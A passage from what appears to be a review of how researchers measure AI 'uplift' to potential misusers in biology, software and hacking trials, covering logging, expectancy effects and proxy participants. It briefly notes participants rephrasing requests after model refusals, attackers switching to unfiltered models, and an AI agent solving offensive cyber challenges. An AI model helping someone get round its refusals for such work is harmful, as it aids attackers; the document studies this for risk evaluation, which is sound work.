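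Neither the number of images nor the amount of text predicted who succeeded in growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use doesn't simply lead to better results. I give this little weight. A typical step up in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes a strong effect. People whose cells keep dying also have more to ask about, so heavy use may be a sign of trouble even when the answers help. To separate the effect of AI use from the effect of having trouble, researchers would have to change how people use AI, for instance by giving more training to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

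Discouragement in the control group could have made AI look more useful than it was, but there is little sign of it in the records. On a standard workload questionnaire, both groups rated their effort at 5.7 in the first week. In the last week, the AI group rated it at 5.1 and the control group at 5.4. The groups also reported similar frustration. But the ratings are self-reported, and participants filled in the questionnaire only for tasks they had worked on that day, so someone who had abandoned the DNA task in week five would no longer have reported how frustrating it was.

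Secret use of AI by the control group doesn't seem to explain much either. When asked at the end, four of the 76 admitted some use and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four changed none of the conclusions.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the control group increasingly thought it would have helped them. Since effort and frustration were similar, Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work. The transcripts support this explanation for the DNA task, where models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. But people who fail may also blame whatever help they had, and people without AI could imagine that it would have solved their problems. Participants' beliefs may also have affected how they worked, an expectancy effect that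 logs can't confirm or rule out.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers suggest that watching laboratory work may teach it better than reading instructions, which is plausible but doesn't fit the results for individual tasks very well. The AI group had its biggest lead in growing cells, which depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, and did slightly worse than the other group on the DNA task, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right sequences at a computer.

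### Observers at Los Alamos

Logs don't record most of what happens at the bench. In a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, observers watched ten employees with no laboratory experience put a gene into bacteria and get them to make a protein. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After second attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three and two respectively. Most failures happened on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right density before starting production.

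When participants got stuck, an expert helped them, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the researchers see how people handled later stages that they would otherwise never have reached, but the success rates therefore don't measure what participants could do without the expert. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* acknowledges this and says that the task may have looked easier for the control group than it was.

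In the preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. A chat log would contain the instruction, but only someone who could see the machine would know it was wrong. Volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. With o1, the invented buttons seemed to disappear, but people complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

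The researchers gave up on significance tests partly because they think that volunteers differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They prefer to divide a task into independent segments and record the number and kind of mistakes in each, with several observers taking notes separately. Observers should write down what people do with the AI system without inferring what they think or feel.

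This is good advice for a study of ten people, and the red button shows how much a description can add. But researchers can't tell from a description whether the AI group made fewer mistakes because of the AI or because its members happened to be more careful. For that they need a larger randomised trial. The researchers' own rule of thumb also calls for large groups. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the rule suggests testing about 100 people with AI, to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. Even then, there would be a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no such success.

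### Novices' notes and half-hourly guesses

The METR post raises the question of how researchers are supposed to go through hundreds of pages to find where a model gave wrong advice. In a study of computer-based biology problems, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio used AI for some of the reading. The models applied a codebook to what participants had written about their work, without access to which group each participant had been in.

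*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers 57 people. Ten, with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, worked on many short tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each. The researchers' software logged participants' messages to the AI models, and every half hour participants submitted their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

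In the half-hourly answers, scores with AI rose over time on most sets of problems, while scores without it barely moved. So participants with AI probably did more than paste in the question and copy the first reply. Stated confidence was a poor guide to actual scores. When participants said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45% with AI and 35% without. But having to state their confidence every half hour may lead participants to reconsider answers they would otherwise have left alone.

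The coded notes suggest that novices relied on the models without fully trusting them. In 80.5% of cases they had asked a model directly for an answer, and in 83.1% they said they had checked something it told them. Doubt about which model to believe appeared in about half the notes. On many of the problems, though, the models scored higher alone than when a novice used them, so some of this independence may have lowered the novices' scores.

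The paper's best-known figure is much weaker evidence. Coders found no complaint about safeguards in 89.6% of the notes. In the abstract, this becomes a claim that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. The questions that prompted the notes were about unhelpful and frustrating replies and never mentioned safeguards, and a participant who was refused once and moved on might not have mentioned it. The percentages also fit a total of 77 cases, more than the 57 people in the study, so some people were apparently counted more than once.

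Other results cast doubt on the coding itself. The coders marked refusals by an AI model in 25% of the AI cases, but also in 22% of the control cases, where participants had no AI. In the paper's statistical model, AI increased the share of answers expressing a sense of being overwhelmed by an estimated 39.5 percentage points, but in the raw counts this feeling appears at least once in 10% of the AI cases and 21% of the control cases. The paper warns against using those counts to compare the groups, but the reversal still needs an explanation. The researchers could probably have checked the refusals against the conversations their software logged.

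### Labelling 143 hours of screen video

Software developers do nearly all their work on a computer, so a screen recording captures far more of their work than of a biologist's. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 developers working on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task.

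Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Developers had predicted before the tasks that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

To see how developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen video, about 29% of all the hours worked, in steps of roughly ten seconds. The labels included writing code, testing it, searching for information, prompting an AI system, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. The researchers then dropped 54 of the 128 recordings, which left 84 hours. They dropped a recording if the developer had cheated, the recording was faulty, or its length differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported.

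With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing and cleanup, so waiting alone can't explain the slowdown. The activity labels don't fully explain it either, because developers also saved some time on writing code and appeared idle somewhat more of the time.

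The recordings were probably most useful for checking whether developers had followed the rules. Developers used no AI in 16% of the labelled tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found only three cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. But the 19% slowdown was calculated from times that developers reported. Such reports can be wrong, and the researchers discarded recordings that did not match them. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other measures of the outcome.

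Some developers said they had used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment about it. A log would record this as ordinary use. The extra use doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown, which was similar among developers who said they had used AI normally.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' by 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

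The main problem was that people avoided working without AI. More developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. There were signs of this in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The recordings couldn't show this because they started only after a developer had submitted a task.

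Timing also became less reliable. Developers now often start an AI agent on one task and work on another while it runs, so an hour of work may cover more than one task. Labelling the video wouldn't entirely solve this, because the screen may show one task while the agent works on the other.

METR is considering several changes:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, could persuade more people to accept working without AI.
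- Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, but would no longer be work they had chosen themselves.
- Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce the selection of tasks, but might drive more people away.

METR is also exploring ways to study how developers use AI outside experiments, including automated analysis of their conversations with coding agents.

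METR plans to keep using questionnaires as well, even though developers in its 2025 study misjudged how AI had affected their speed. In a later survey by METR (2026), people typically said that AI had made them three times as fast and had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the developers' error.

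Biology trials avoid some of these problems because they already use fixed tasks and assign each person to one group. But as people get used to AI, volunteers may become just as reluctant to spend eight weeks without it, and those who still agree may be the ones who would have gained least from it.

### Intentions, observation and secrecy

Even a complete log doesn't show what a person intended. If a volunteer requests the same material twice, researchers would have to ask her whether she spilled the first bottle or is preparing a spare because it costs her nothing.

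Recording may also change what people do. The students looking up prices worked harder while an experimenter watched them, and a volunteer who knows that researchers will read her chats may avoid questions that make her look foolish or sinister. None of these trials compared people who were recorded with people who weren't. Researchers could test part of the effect by reminding a random half of the volunteers at each login that staff read the chats. If those volunteers ask fewer basic questions than the others, the logs probably miss some questions people would ask in private.

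Outsiders can rarely check how researchers interpreted the records, but METR released the data from both of its developer experiments. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses the data to estimate that AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to help substantially, compared with 6% overall. That fits METR's suspicion that developers held back the tasks where AI would have helped most.

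Times and forecasts are fairly harmless to publish, but screen video can expose private messages, and conversations about making a virus could help someone make one. Hong and colleagues made their plans and analysis code public but do not list the transcripts among the available materials. Researchers could still publish their codebooks and counts, and let a few outside reviewers code a sample of the conversations in a secure room. The reviewers would need to report only how often they agreed with the original codes.

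## Expectations and hypothesis guessing in trials that cannot be blinded

A volunteer in an uplift trial always knows whether she has an AI system, whereas patients in a drug trial usually don't know whether their pill contains the drug. She can usually also guess what the researchers are comparing. Logs don't show what she would have done if she hadn't known her group. Part of the measured uplift may therefore come from participants' beliefs about AI or the study rather than from the model's output.

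### Orne's good subject

The standard account of this problem comes from Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*. Orne was looking for a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to do it. In one attempt, he gave each person about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet. The experimenter took away their watches and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. Another group had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they also tended to continue for hours. Afterwards, people explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, but they gave Orne the idea that volunteers assume an experiment has a purpose and want it to succeed.

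A volunteer who wants to be a "good subject" tries to work out what the researchers expect and then behaves in a way that supports it, often without realising. The cues she uses, which Orne called demand characteristics, include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. In an uplift trial, volunteers can learn most of the hypothesis from the procedure once they hear that some people will get AI and others won't.

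Volunteers may not always help, however. Orne suspected that cues work best when they aren't obvious. He thought that people who become fully aware of what the experimenter wants tend to "lean over backwards to be honest", which biases the result the other way. Volunteers may also disagree about what the researchers want, for example whether they hope to expose a dangerous model or to show that it is safe.

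Orne also describes an experiment on what happens when people know they are controls. Volunteers spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, water and a sandwich, so neither group was deprived of anything. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button. The other ten people had no button, and the researchers told them they were the control group for a study of sensory deprivation. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction expected from studies of real sensory deprivation, although only six differences were significant, at a lenient 10% level.

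### Four effects on measured uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists differences in motivation among the problems that a properly randomised design solves. Randomisation balances the motivation that people bring to a trial, but the assignment itself can still encourage one group and discourage the other in at least four ways.

Volunteers who guess the hypothesis may act to confirm it. If they think the researchers hope to find that AI helps, those with AI may work harder and those without it may hold back, which raises measured uplift. Measured uplift falls if they act on the belief that the researchers hope for the opposite result, or if they overcorrect to avoid favoring the result they think the researchers want.

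Volunteers with AI may also expect it to work, whatever they think the researchers want. This probably raises uplift in most cases, because people who expect to succeed have a reason to try again after a failure. But they may also check the model's advice less carefully, which would lower uplift.

Control participants may give up because they feel they got the worse deal. Textbooks call this resentful demoralisation. It lowers the control group's scores, which raises the measured uplift.

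Control participants may instead try harder to compete, which lowers the measured uplift. This is often called the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A control participant who is eager to keep up might also secretly use AI. Paskov and colleagues note that bonuses meant to imitate real motives can tempt people to do this.

The table shows how the four effects could combine in an invented trial. The figures are changes in each group's average score, in points.

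| Cause | AI group | Internet-only group | Change in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real help from the model | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Expecting AI to work | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Helping the hypothesis | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Controls giving up | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Controls competing | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Total | +10 | −3 | +13 |

The trial would measure an uplift of 13 points, more than twice what the model contributed. If competition added 12 points to the control group instead of 2, the trial would measure an uplift of only 3 points.

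### How large the effects are where researchers have measured them

In 2018, the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth published a method for estimating limits on the size of the first effect. They told some participants that they expected a high answer and others that they expected a low one. If ordinary cues are weaker than these explicit messages, the answer people would give without any cue should lie between the two groups' averages. The messages changed people's behaviour only slightly, with the averages about 0.13 standard deviations apart across 11 standard tasks. People changed their behaviour much more when the researchers said that participants would be doing them a favour, and the gap grew to about 0.6 standard deviations.

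The same method could work in an uplift trial. Researchers would tell a random half of each group that they expect AI to help with the task, and tell the other half that they don't expect it to. Suppose the AI group averages 62 and the control group 48 after the first message, and they average 58 and 52 after the second. Uplift is then 14 points with the first message and 6 with the second, and the figure without any wish to please the researchers should be somewhere in between. However, this method requires many participants. It would have split the 153 volunteers in Cambridge into four groups of about 38, which is far too small for an outcome that only nine people achieved.

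The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found even less of an effect in 2019. They repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to answer as expected did not do so consistently. That is reassuring for online surveys, which take a few minutes and involve no contact with the researcher, but a volunteer who sees the same laboratory staff for eight weeks has more reason to care what they want.

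Some evidence on the other effects comes from a few medical trials that randomly assign patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same comparison. In 2014, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 12 such trials and found that unblinding exaggerated the benefits patients reported by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. However, ten of the 12 were trials of acupuncture, and in the other two the exaggeration was only 0.17 and might have been chance. Two trials also had observers judge the outcome, and the reviewers saw no sign of exaggeration in those judgments.

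Control patients who knew they weren't getting the treatment were also about 1.8 times as likely to drop out as those who didn't know. This is probably the best available evidence that controls give up, though patients may leave a trial to seek treatment elsewhere. Laboratory volunteers have no illness to treat, so they wouldn't have that reason to leave. In 2020, a much broader review by Helene Moustgaard and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded trials in 142 meta-analyses and found no difference on average. These were separate trials that may have differed in other ways, so the review doesn't overturn the earlier result.

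An uplift trial that asked volunteers how much AI had helped them might therefore greatly overestimate the benefit. A trial that counts living cell cultures avoids exaggerated reports, but dropouts can still distort its results.

### Telling people that they have AI help

Several experiments have tested the second effect directly by giving people a sham AI system. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people unscramble letters into words. They analysed data from 255 people in the first experiment, who all read about three versions of the task before learning which one they would get. The first version offered no assistance. In the second, the software supposedly adjusted the puzzles to the person's errors, and in the third, an AI supposedly detected stress through a webcam and chose suitable puzzles. In fact,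 everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

The groups solved 71%, 71% and 68% of the puzzles, with no significant differences. The unassisted group was much like the controls in an uplift trial, since its members knew that other people were supposedly getting help. They showed no sign of giving up, but they had only about 15 minutes to become discouraged.

In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still thought they had done better with it. They solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without it. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −5 to 6 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

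Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected to gain more from the AI tended to gain more (a correlation of .28). Strong expectations may improve performance, but practice could also explain the correlation. People stated their expectations before each round, so someone who improved with practice in the first round could both expect more and do better in the second.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) found that people performed slightly better when they believed an AI was helping them. People had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, while an AI supposedly adapted the pace to their stress. They responded in 604 milliseconds on average when they believed the AI was on and 611 when they believed it was off, and got 90.1% right compared with 89.4%. Practice made more difference,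 cutting the average from 619 milliseconds in the first half to 596 in the second. The benefit was no smaller for people who later said they hadn't believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused the improvement.

Kloft and colleagues had half their participants read that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, yet these participants still expected to do better with it. The researchers concluded that high expectations of AI persist despite negative descriptions. Their online follow-up with 90 people partly contradicts this. Everyone read the negative description, but about half had to answer questions correctly to show that they had understood it. That half expected less from the AI and did not expect it to help them get more answers right. Some people may therefore have kept high expectations of the AI only because they read the description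 carelessly.

In the newest of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers described it as having no AI, predictive AI or AI guided by a sensor on the student's other hand. On a seven-point scale, the students' expectations rose from 3.6 without AI to about 5.6 for both kinds of AI. Their speed, accuracy and reported effort hardly changed. None suspected a deception, and many described the supposedly AI-assisted mouse as smoother or faster.

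Believing that an AI is helping them might change what people attempt even if it doesn't improve their performance. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted people with a cap of electrodes and told them that an AI would sharpen their minds with inaudible sounds, but played none. The 27 people they analysed played a card game in which each new card won points, except for a few that lost a lot. On average, they expected to score 480 points with the cap working and 347 without it.

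The description had no clear effect on how many cards people turned over, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that anticipating augmentation increases risk-taking. Only those who expected the largest gains took more risk when they thought the cap was on. Those expectations were not randomly assigned, so some other trait associated with them may explain the difference. Nor does the study establish that the description had no effect. Villa and colleagues call the average effect negligible because it was smaller than one card, but given how they coded the two conditions, their interval extends to about two cards, compared with an average of 18 or 19 turned over.

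These experiments suggest that believing they have help from AI reliably raises people's expectations but does little for their performance on a short, fixed task. The developers in METR's study also forecast that AI would save them time, and then took longer with it. In a laboratory, though, confidence would probably matter most when someone has to decide whether to repeat a procedure that has already failed several times, and the sham experiments didn't test decisions like that.

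### A confound or part of using AI

Paskov and colleagues raised this problem after interviewing 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, seven of which concerned the worst a malicious user might do. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the paper offers less evidence about how developers handle the problem in their own trials. The paper describes nine kinds of remedy but links only one, analysis after the trial, to expectancy effects.

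Paskov and colleagues argue that researchers must choose whether to treat behaviour driven by expectations as a confound to control for or as part of realistic AI use. The right choice depends on the claim the study is meant to support.

Expectation is a confound when the claim is about what a particular model can do, because a weaker model with the same reputation would make people just as confident. In the invented trial above, the right figure for such a claim is 6 points. That figure is also more relevant to someone deciding whether to release a model when similar ones are already available, because attackers who believe in AI can get the same confidence from those.

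If the claim is about what happens when people get access to AI, the effect of their confidence in AI counts as part of the result, which is 9 points. This figure applies only to people about as confident as the volunteers, and confidence changes. The AI group in Cambridge had a lower opinion of AI at the end of the trial than near the beginning.

Neither claim justifies the full 13 points. Outside a study, a person with only a search engine has no researcher to please and isn't in a control group, so she has no reason to feel cheated or to compete. The argument that expectation is part of real use applies to only one of the four effects.

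### What the remedies can and can't fix

The easiest remedy is to blind the people who judge the results, as the Cambridge trial did. This prevents an assessor from giving one group the benefit of the doubt, but it doesn't correct for differences in effort, because the volunteers have finished working by the time she sees their samples. Suppose two volunteers each lose a cell culture. The one with AI is confident and tries three more times, while the one without it goes home. If the last culture lives, the assessor will correctly record a success without knowing whose culture it was, and the effect of the extra effort will count as uplift. Blinding may also fail with written plans, since an assessor can often recognise a model's prose.

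Objective outcomes have the same limit. A test for living cells avoids the exaggeration possible in a patient's report, but it can't show whether confidence or good advice produced the result.

An active control addresses the problem more directly. Von Felten and colleagues recommend an active control or a placebo for studies that compare new technology with old. In an uplift trial, the control group could use an older model in the same interface, with both groups told only that they have an AI assistant. Their expectations should then be similar, at least until the older model starts making mistakes, and nobody feels left out. This design suits claims about a model, but it can't show how much AI adds to a search engine. Measuring that would still require a third group with only the internet. A true placebo is hardly possible, because people would notice within minutes that a sham chatbot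 was useless. The sham systems described above went undetected because they supposedly worked in the background.

If the control group must go without AI, researchers could promise them access to it after the trial, which is easy to do and might reduce resentment. Neutral recruitment text is also easy to write, but the results of Kloft and colleagues suggest that it won't produce neutral expectations. Volunteers have already heard a lot about AI, and some won't read the text carefully.

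When a trial cannot be blinded, researchers can measure participants' expectations. Before assigning people to groups, they should ask everyone how well they think they would do with AI and without it, then check whether uplift is larger among those who expected AI to help more. Asking again afterwards helps describe what happened, but adjusting the results for the later answers would be a mistake. By then a volunteer's confidence partly reflects how good the model's advice was, so the adjustment would remove some of the real effect.

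Researchers can also ask people after the trial what they thought it was for. Participants may hide what they worked out, like the students who realised their feedback was false. Orne pointed out that researchers have little reason to press them, because they don't want to lose the data. He called this a "pact of ignorance". He advised asking people to guess if they say they don't know, and using an interviewer who doesn't know how they performed.

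Orne's other suggestion avoids the pact, and uplift researchers could use it before they recruit anyone. They would show the recruitment notice and the laboratory to people from the same pool as the volunteers, explain both groups, and ask them what the researchers seem to want and how hard they themselves would work in each group. These people couldn't take part in the trial later, and their predictions about themselves may be wrong. But if most of them say they would lose interest without AI, the researchers learn that their control group is likely to give up.

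## Whether uplift participants behave like real misusers

Researchers who study misuse want to know how much AI would help an attacker, but they can't recruit people who are planning an attack. Instead, they use proxy participants, lawful volunteers who stand in for malicious actors. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed described recruitment as a central limit on how far uplift results apply outside the study, because students and professionals have different motives, incentives and constraints from real adversaries.

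Some of these differences change how many people succeed, with or without AI. Others change how much AI adds, and many probably do both.

| | Volunteer | Malicious actor | What the difference mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Wants the pay, or is curious | Wants to cause harm or profit from it | Overall success |
| Persistence | Can leave when she is discouraged | May continue after many failures | Both |
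| Time | Has a fixed number of hours or weeks | May have years, or only spare evenings | Both |
| Fear of arrest | Has none | May stop early or never start | Overall success |
| Secrecy | Can work openly | Has to hide purchases and can't easily ask for advice | Both |
| Skill | Has whatever skill the researchers recruited for | May be a beginner or an expert | Both |
| Choice of method | Does the assigned task | Can switch to an easier one | Both |
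| AI refusals | May move on, or may have a model without safeguards | May rephrase the request or change models | The difference AI makes |

A tool that halves the work matters more to someone with a deadline than to someone with years to spare. Secrecy could increase or reduce the tool's effect. A person who can't consult a colleague has more use for a chatbot, but he may avoid it if he thinks the company that runs it reads his messages.

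An attacker's freedom to choose a method is especially hard to reproduce. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. An attacker might choose the route on which AI helps most, so a trial of a single route could understate the danger. They might also find a route that needs no AI.

### How persistence changes the result

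A simple model shows why the direction of the error isn't obvious. Suppose that

chance of success = chance of persisting × chance of succeeding if one persists

In the first of two invented trials, AI raises volunteers' chance of persisting from 0.5 to 0.7 and their chance of succeeding if they persist from 0.20 to 0.25. In the second, half of each group persists, and AI raises the chance of succeeding from 0.20 to 0.40. Determined actors have a 0.95 chance of persisting with or without AI.

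| | Internet only | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, volunteers | 10% | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| First trial, determined actors | 19% | 23.75% | 4.75 points |
| Second trial, volunteers | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Second trial, determined actors | 19% | 38% | 19 points |

The first trial overstates the uplift for determined actors because much of the uplift it measured came from keeping volunteers from giving up, and determined actors don't need that help. The second trial understates it by almost half because the volunteers who gave up didn't benefit from the better advice.

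Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it. This solves one of the two problems. In the second trial, the ratio is 2 for both volunteers and determined actors. In the first, it is 1.75 for volunteers but 1.25 for determined actors, so the ratio still overstates AI's effect on determined actors when AI makes volunteers more persistent.

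In the model, people either persist or give up, but they can also differ in how many times they try. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 10% with it. For someone who tries once, the uplift is 5 points. After ten independent attempts, the chances of success are 40% and 65%, an uplift of 25 points. After 50, they are 92% and over 99%, and the uplift falls to about 7 points. AI would then mostly save the attacker time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, since a beginner who doesn't understand her mistake may repeat it every time.

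To estimate uplift for determined actors, researchers could offer a random half of each group a large bonus for finishing. This would be better than excluding the people who gave up, which, as with low effort, doesn't give the right figure. If uplift is smaller among those offered the bonus, AI was probably helping partly by keeping people motivated. The trial would need four groups instead of two.

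### RAND's hacking trial

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, found signs of this kind of motivation. The research organisation RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants tried to complete three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half had AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had none.

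Most estimates of uplift for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those results are weak evidence about what a more persistent or more skilled person could have done.

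AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. A determined attacker could use the skills but wouldn't need the motivation, and the published findings don't separate the two.

Whether the motivation counts as a bias depends on which attackers the study is about. If it is about committed criminals, the motivation is a bias, because they would continue anyway. But a bored teenager who would normally give up on hacking after an hour might carry on if a chatbot got him through the first steps, and in that case the motivation is part of the danger. Aguirre and colleagues seem to have such people in mind when they urge AI companies not to enable new would-be attackers. They also advise security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer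 because they have AI.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped slower people finish, comparing only the finishers would understate the time it saved.

Refusals affected the result too. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker might be more willing than a volunteer to keep rephrasing a request, or might switch to a model without safeguards, so the trial could understate how much AI would help him. The Cambridge laboratory trial avoided this problem by giving volunteers models without the usual safety filters, but its results can't show how well those filters work.

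### When an agent does the work

In RAND's follow-up a month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands and check the results itself. It used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The human participants in the earlier study had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025.

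An agent like this makes the volunteer's persistence much less important, because almost anyone can keep going for an hour if the software does the work. Suppose 95% of volunteers and 98% of attackers persist that long, and the agent then succeeds 90% of the time. Their success rates would be about 86% and 88%, so a bored student would be a good proxy for a determined criminal on that task. They would still differ in whether they would start at all, which a trial can't measure because the researchers ask everyone to start.

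The follow-up wasn't a trial of users, however. The researchers had all worked on the original study, so they may have been better than a beginner at recognising a stuck process. They also changed both the models and the way they used them, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the agent. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which is worrying as a finding about attacks but also means that not every model started from scratch.

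Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study test the AI system alone, alongside people with and without it. If the system alone does as well as people using it, more effort from the users might add little. If it does better, as it did on many of the biology problems that novices tried, the volunteers may be making its results worse, and a more skilful user could get more out of it than they did.

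User effort probably still matters in real attacks. The systems in RAND's challenges were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. An attacker facing such defenders might have to decide whether to wait, change targets or give up. In laboratory work, somebody still has to handle the samples, so an agent can't remove the need for persistence in the same way.

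### Bonuses and expert samples

Where effort does matter, the obvious remedy is to pay for results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends trying to make participants as motivated as the people in threat models, who are often highly driven and persistent. It suggests an hourly wage suited to participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Milestone bonuses seem better than a single prize for finishing, because a participant who decides she can't finish still has a reason to continue.

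Such payments are common in related research. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI, and 36 gave a purpose for using incentives, mostly to make the experiments more realistic. GrammaTech's *Cyber Security Study Stage 3 Released*, a call for volunteers for a hacking experiment, offered $5 to $75 for each objective a participant completed.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* agrees that paying participants could imitate an attacker's motivation, but warns that pay may attract people who care mainly about the money and approach the task differently. It also warns against paying so much that people feel coerced or indebted. An ethics board might therefore reject a payment large enough to make a volunteer as persistent as an attacker.

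Even an ideal bonus wouldn't give volunteers an attacker's intent. It pays them to finish the task the researchers set, while an attacker wants a result and may drop the task if he finds an easier way. The bonus also gives volunteers no reason to hide what they are doing. It is worth using to correct for low effort, but volunteers may still make different choices from attackers. And as the school tests showed, money doesn't help people much if they don't know how to do the task.

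Recruiting experts addresses that last problem. Experts ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes, so they may gain dangerous abilities from AI well before beginners do. Some past attackers were also experts. The FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But there are far more beginners. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists would have 0.2 on average. The real rates are unknown and may differ between the groups, which is a reason to test both.

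The evidence is mixed on whether novices or experts gain more. Novices seemed to gain more in RAND's hacking trial. In a 2024 OpenAI study of planning for biological misuse, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. OpenAI did not find these gains statistically significant. Experts are also expensive, and OpenAI paid them $100 an hour, according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

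### Playing the attacker in 2023

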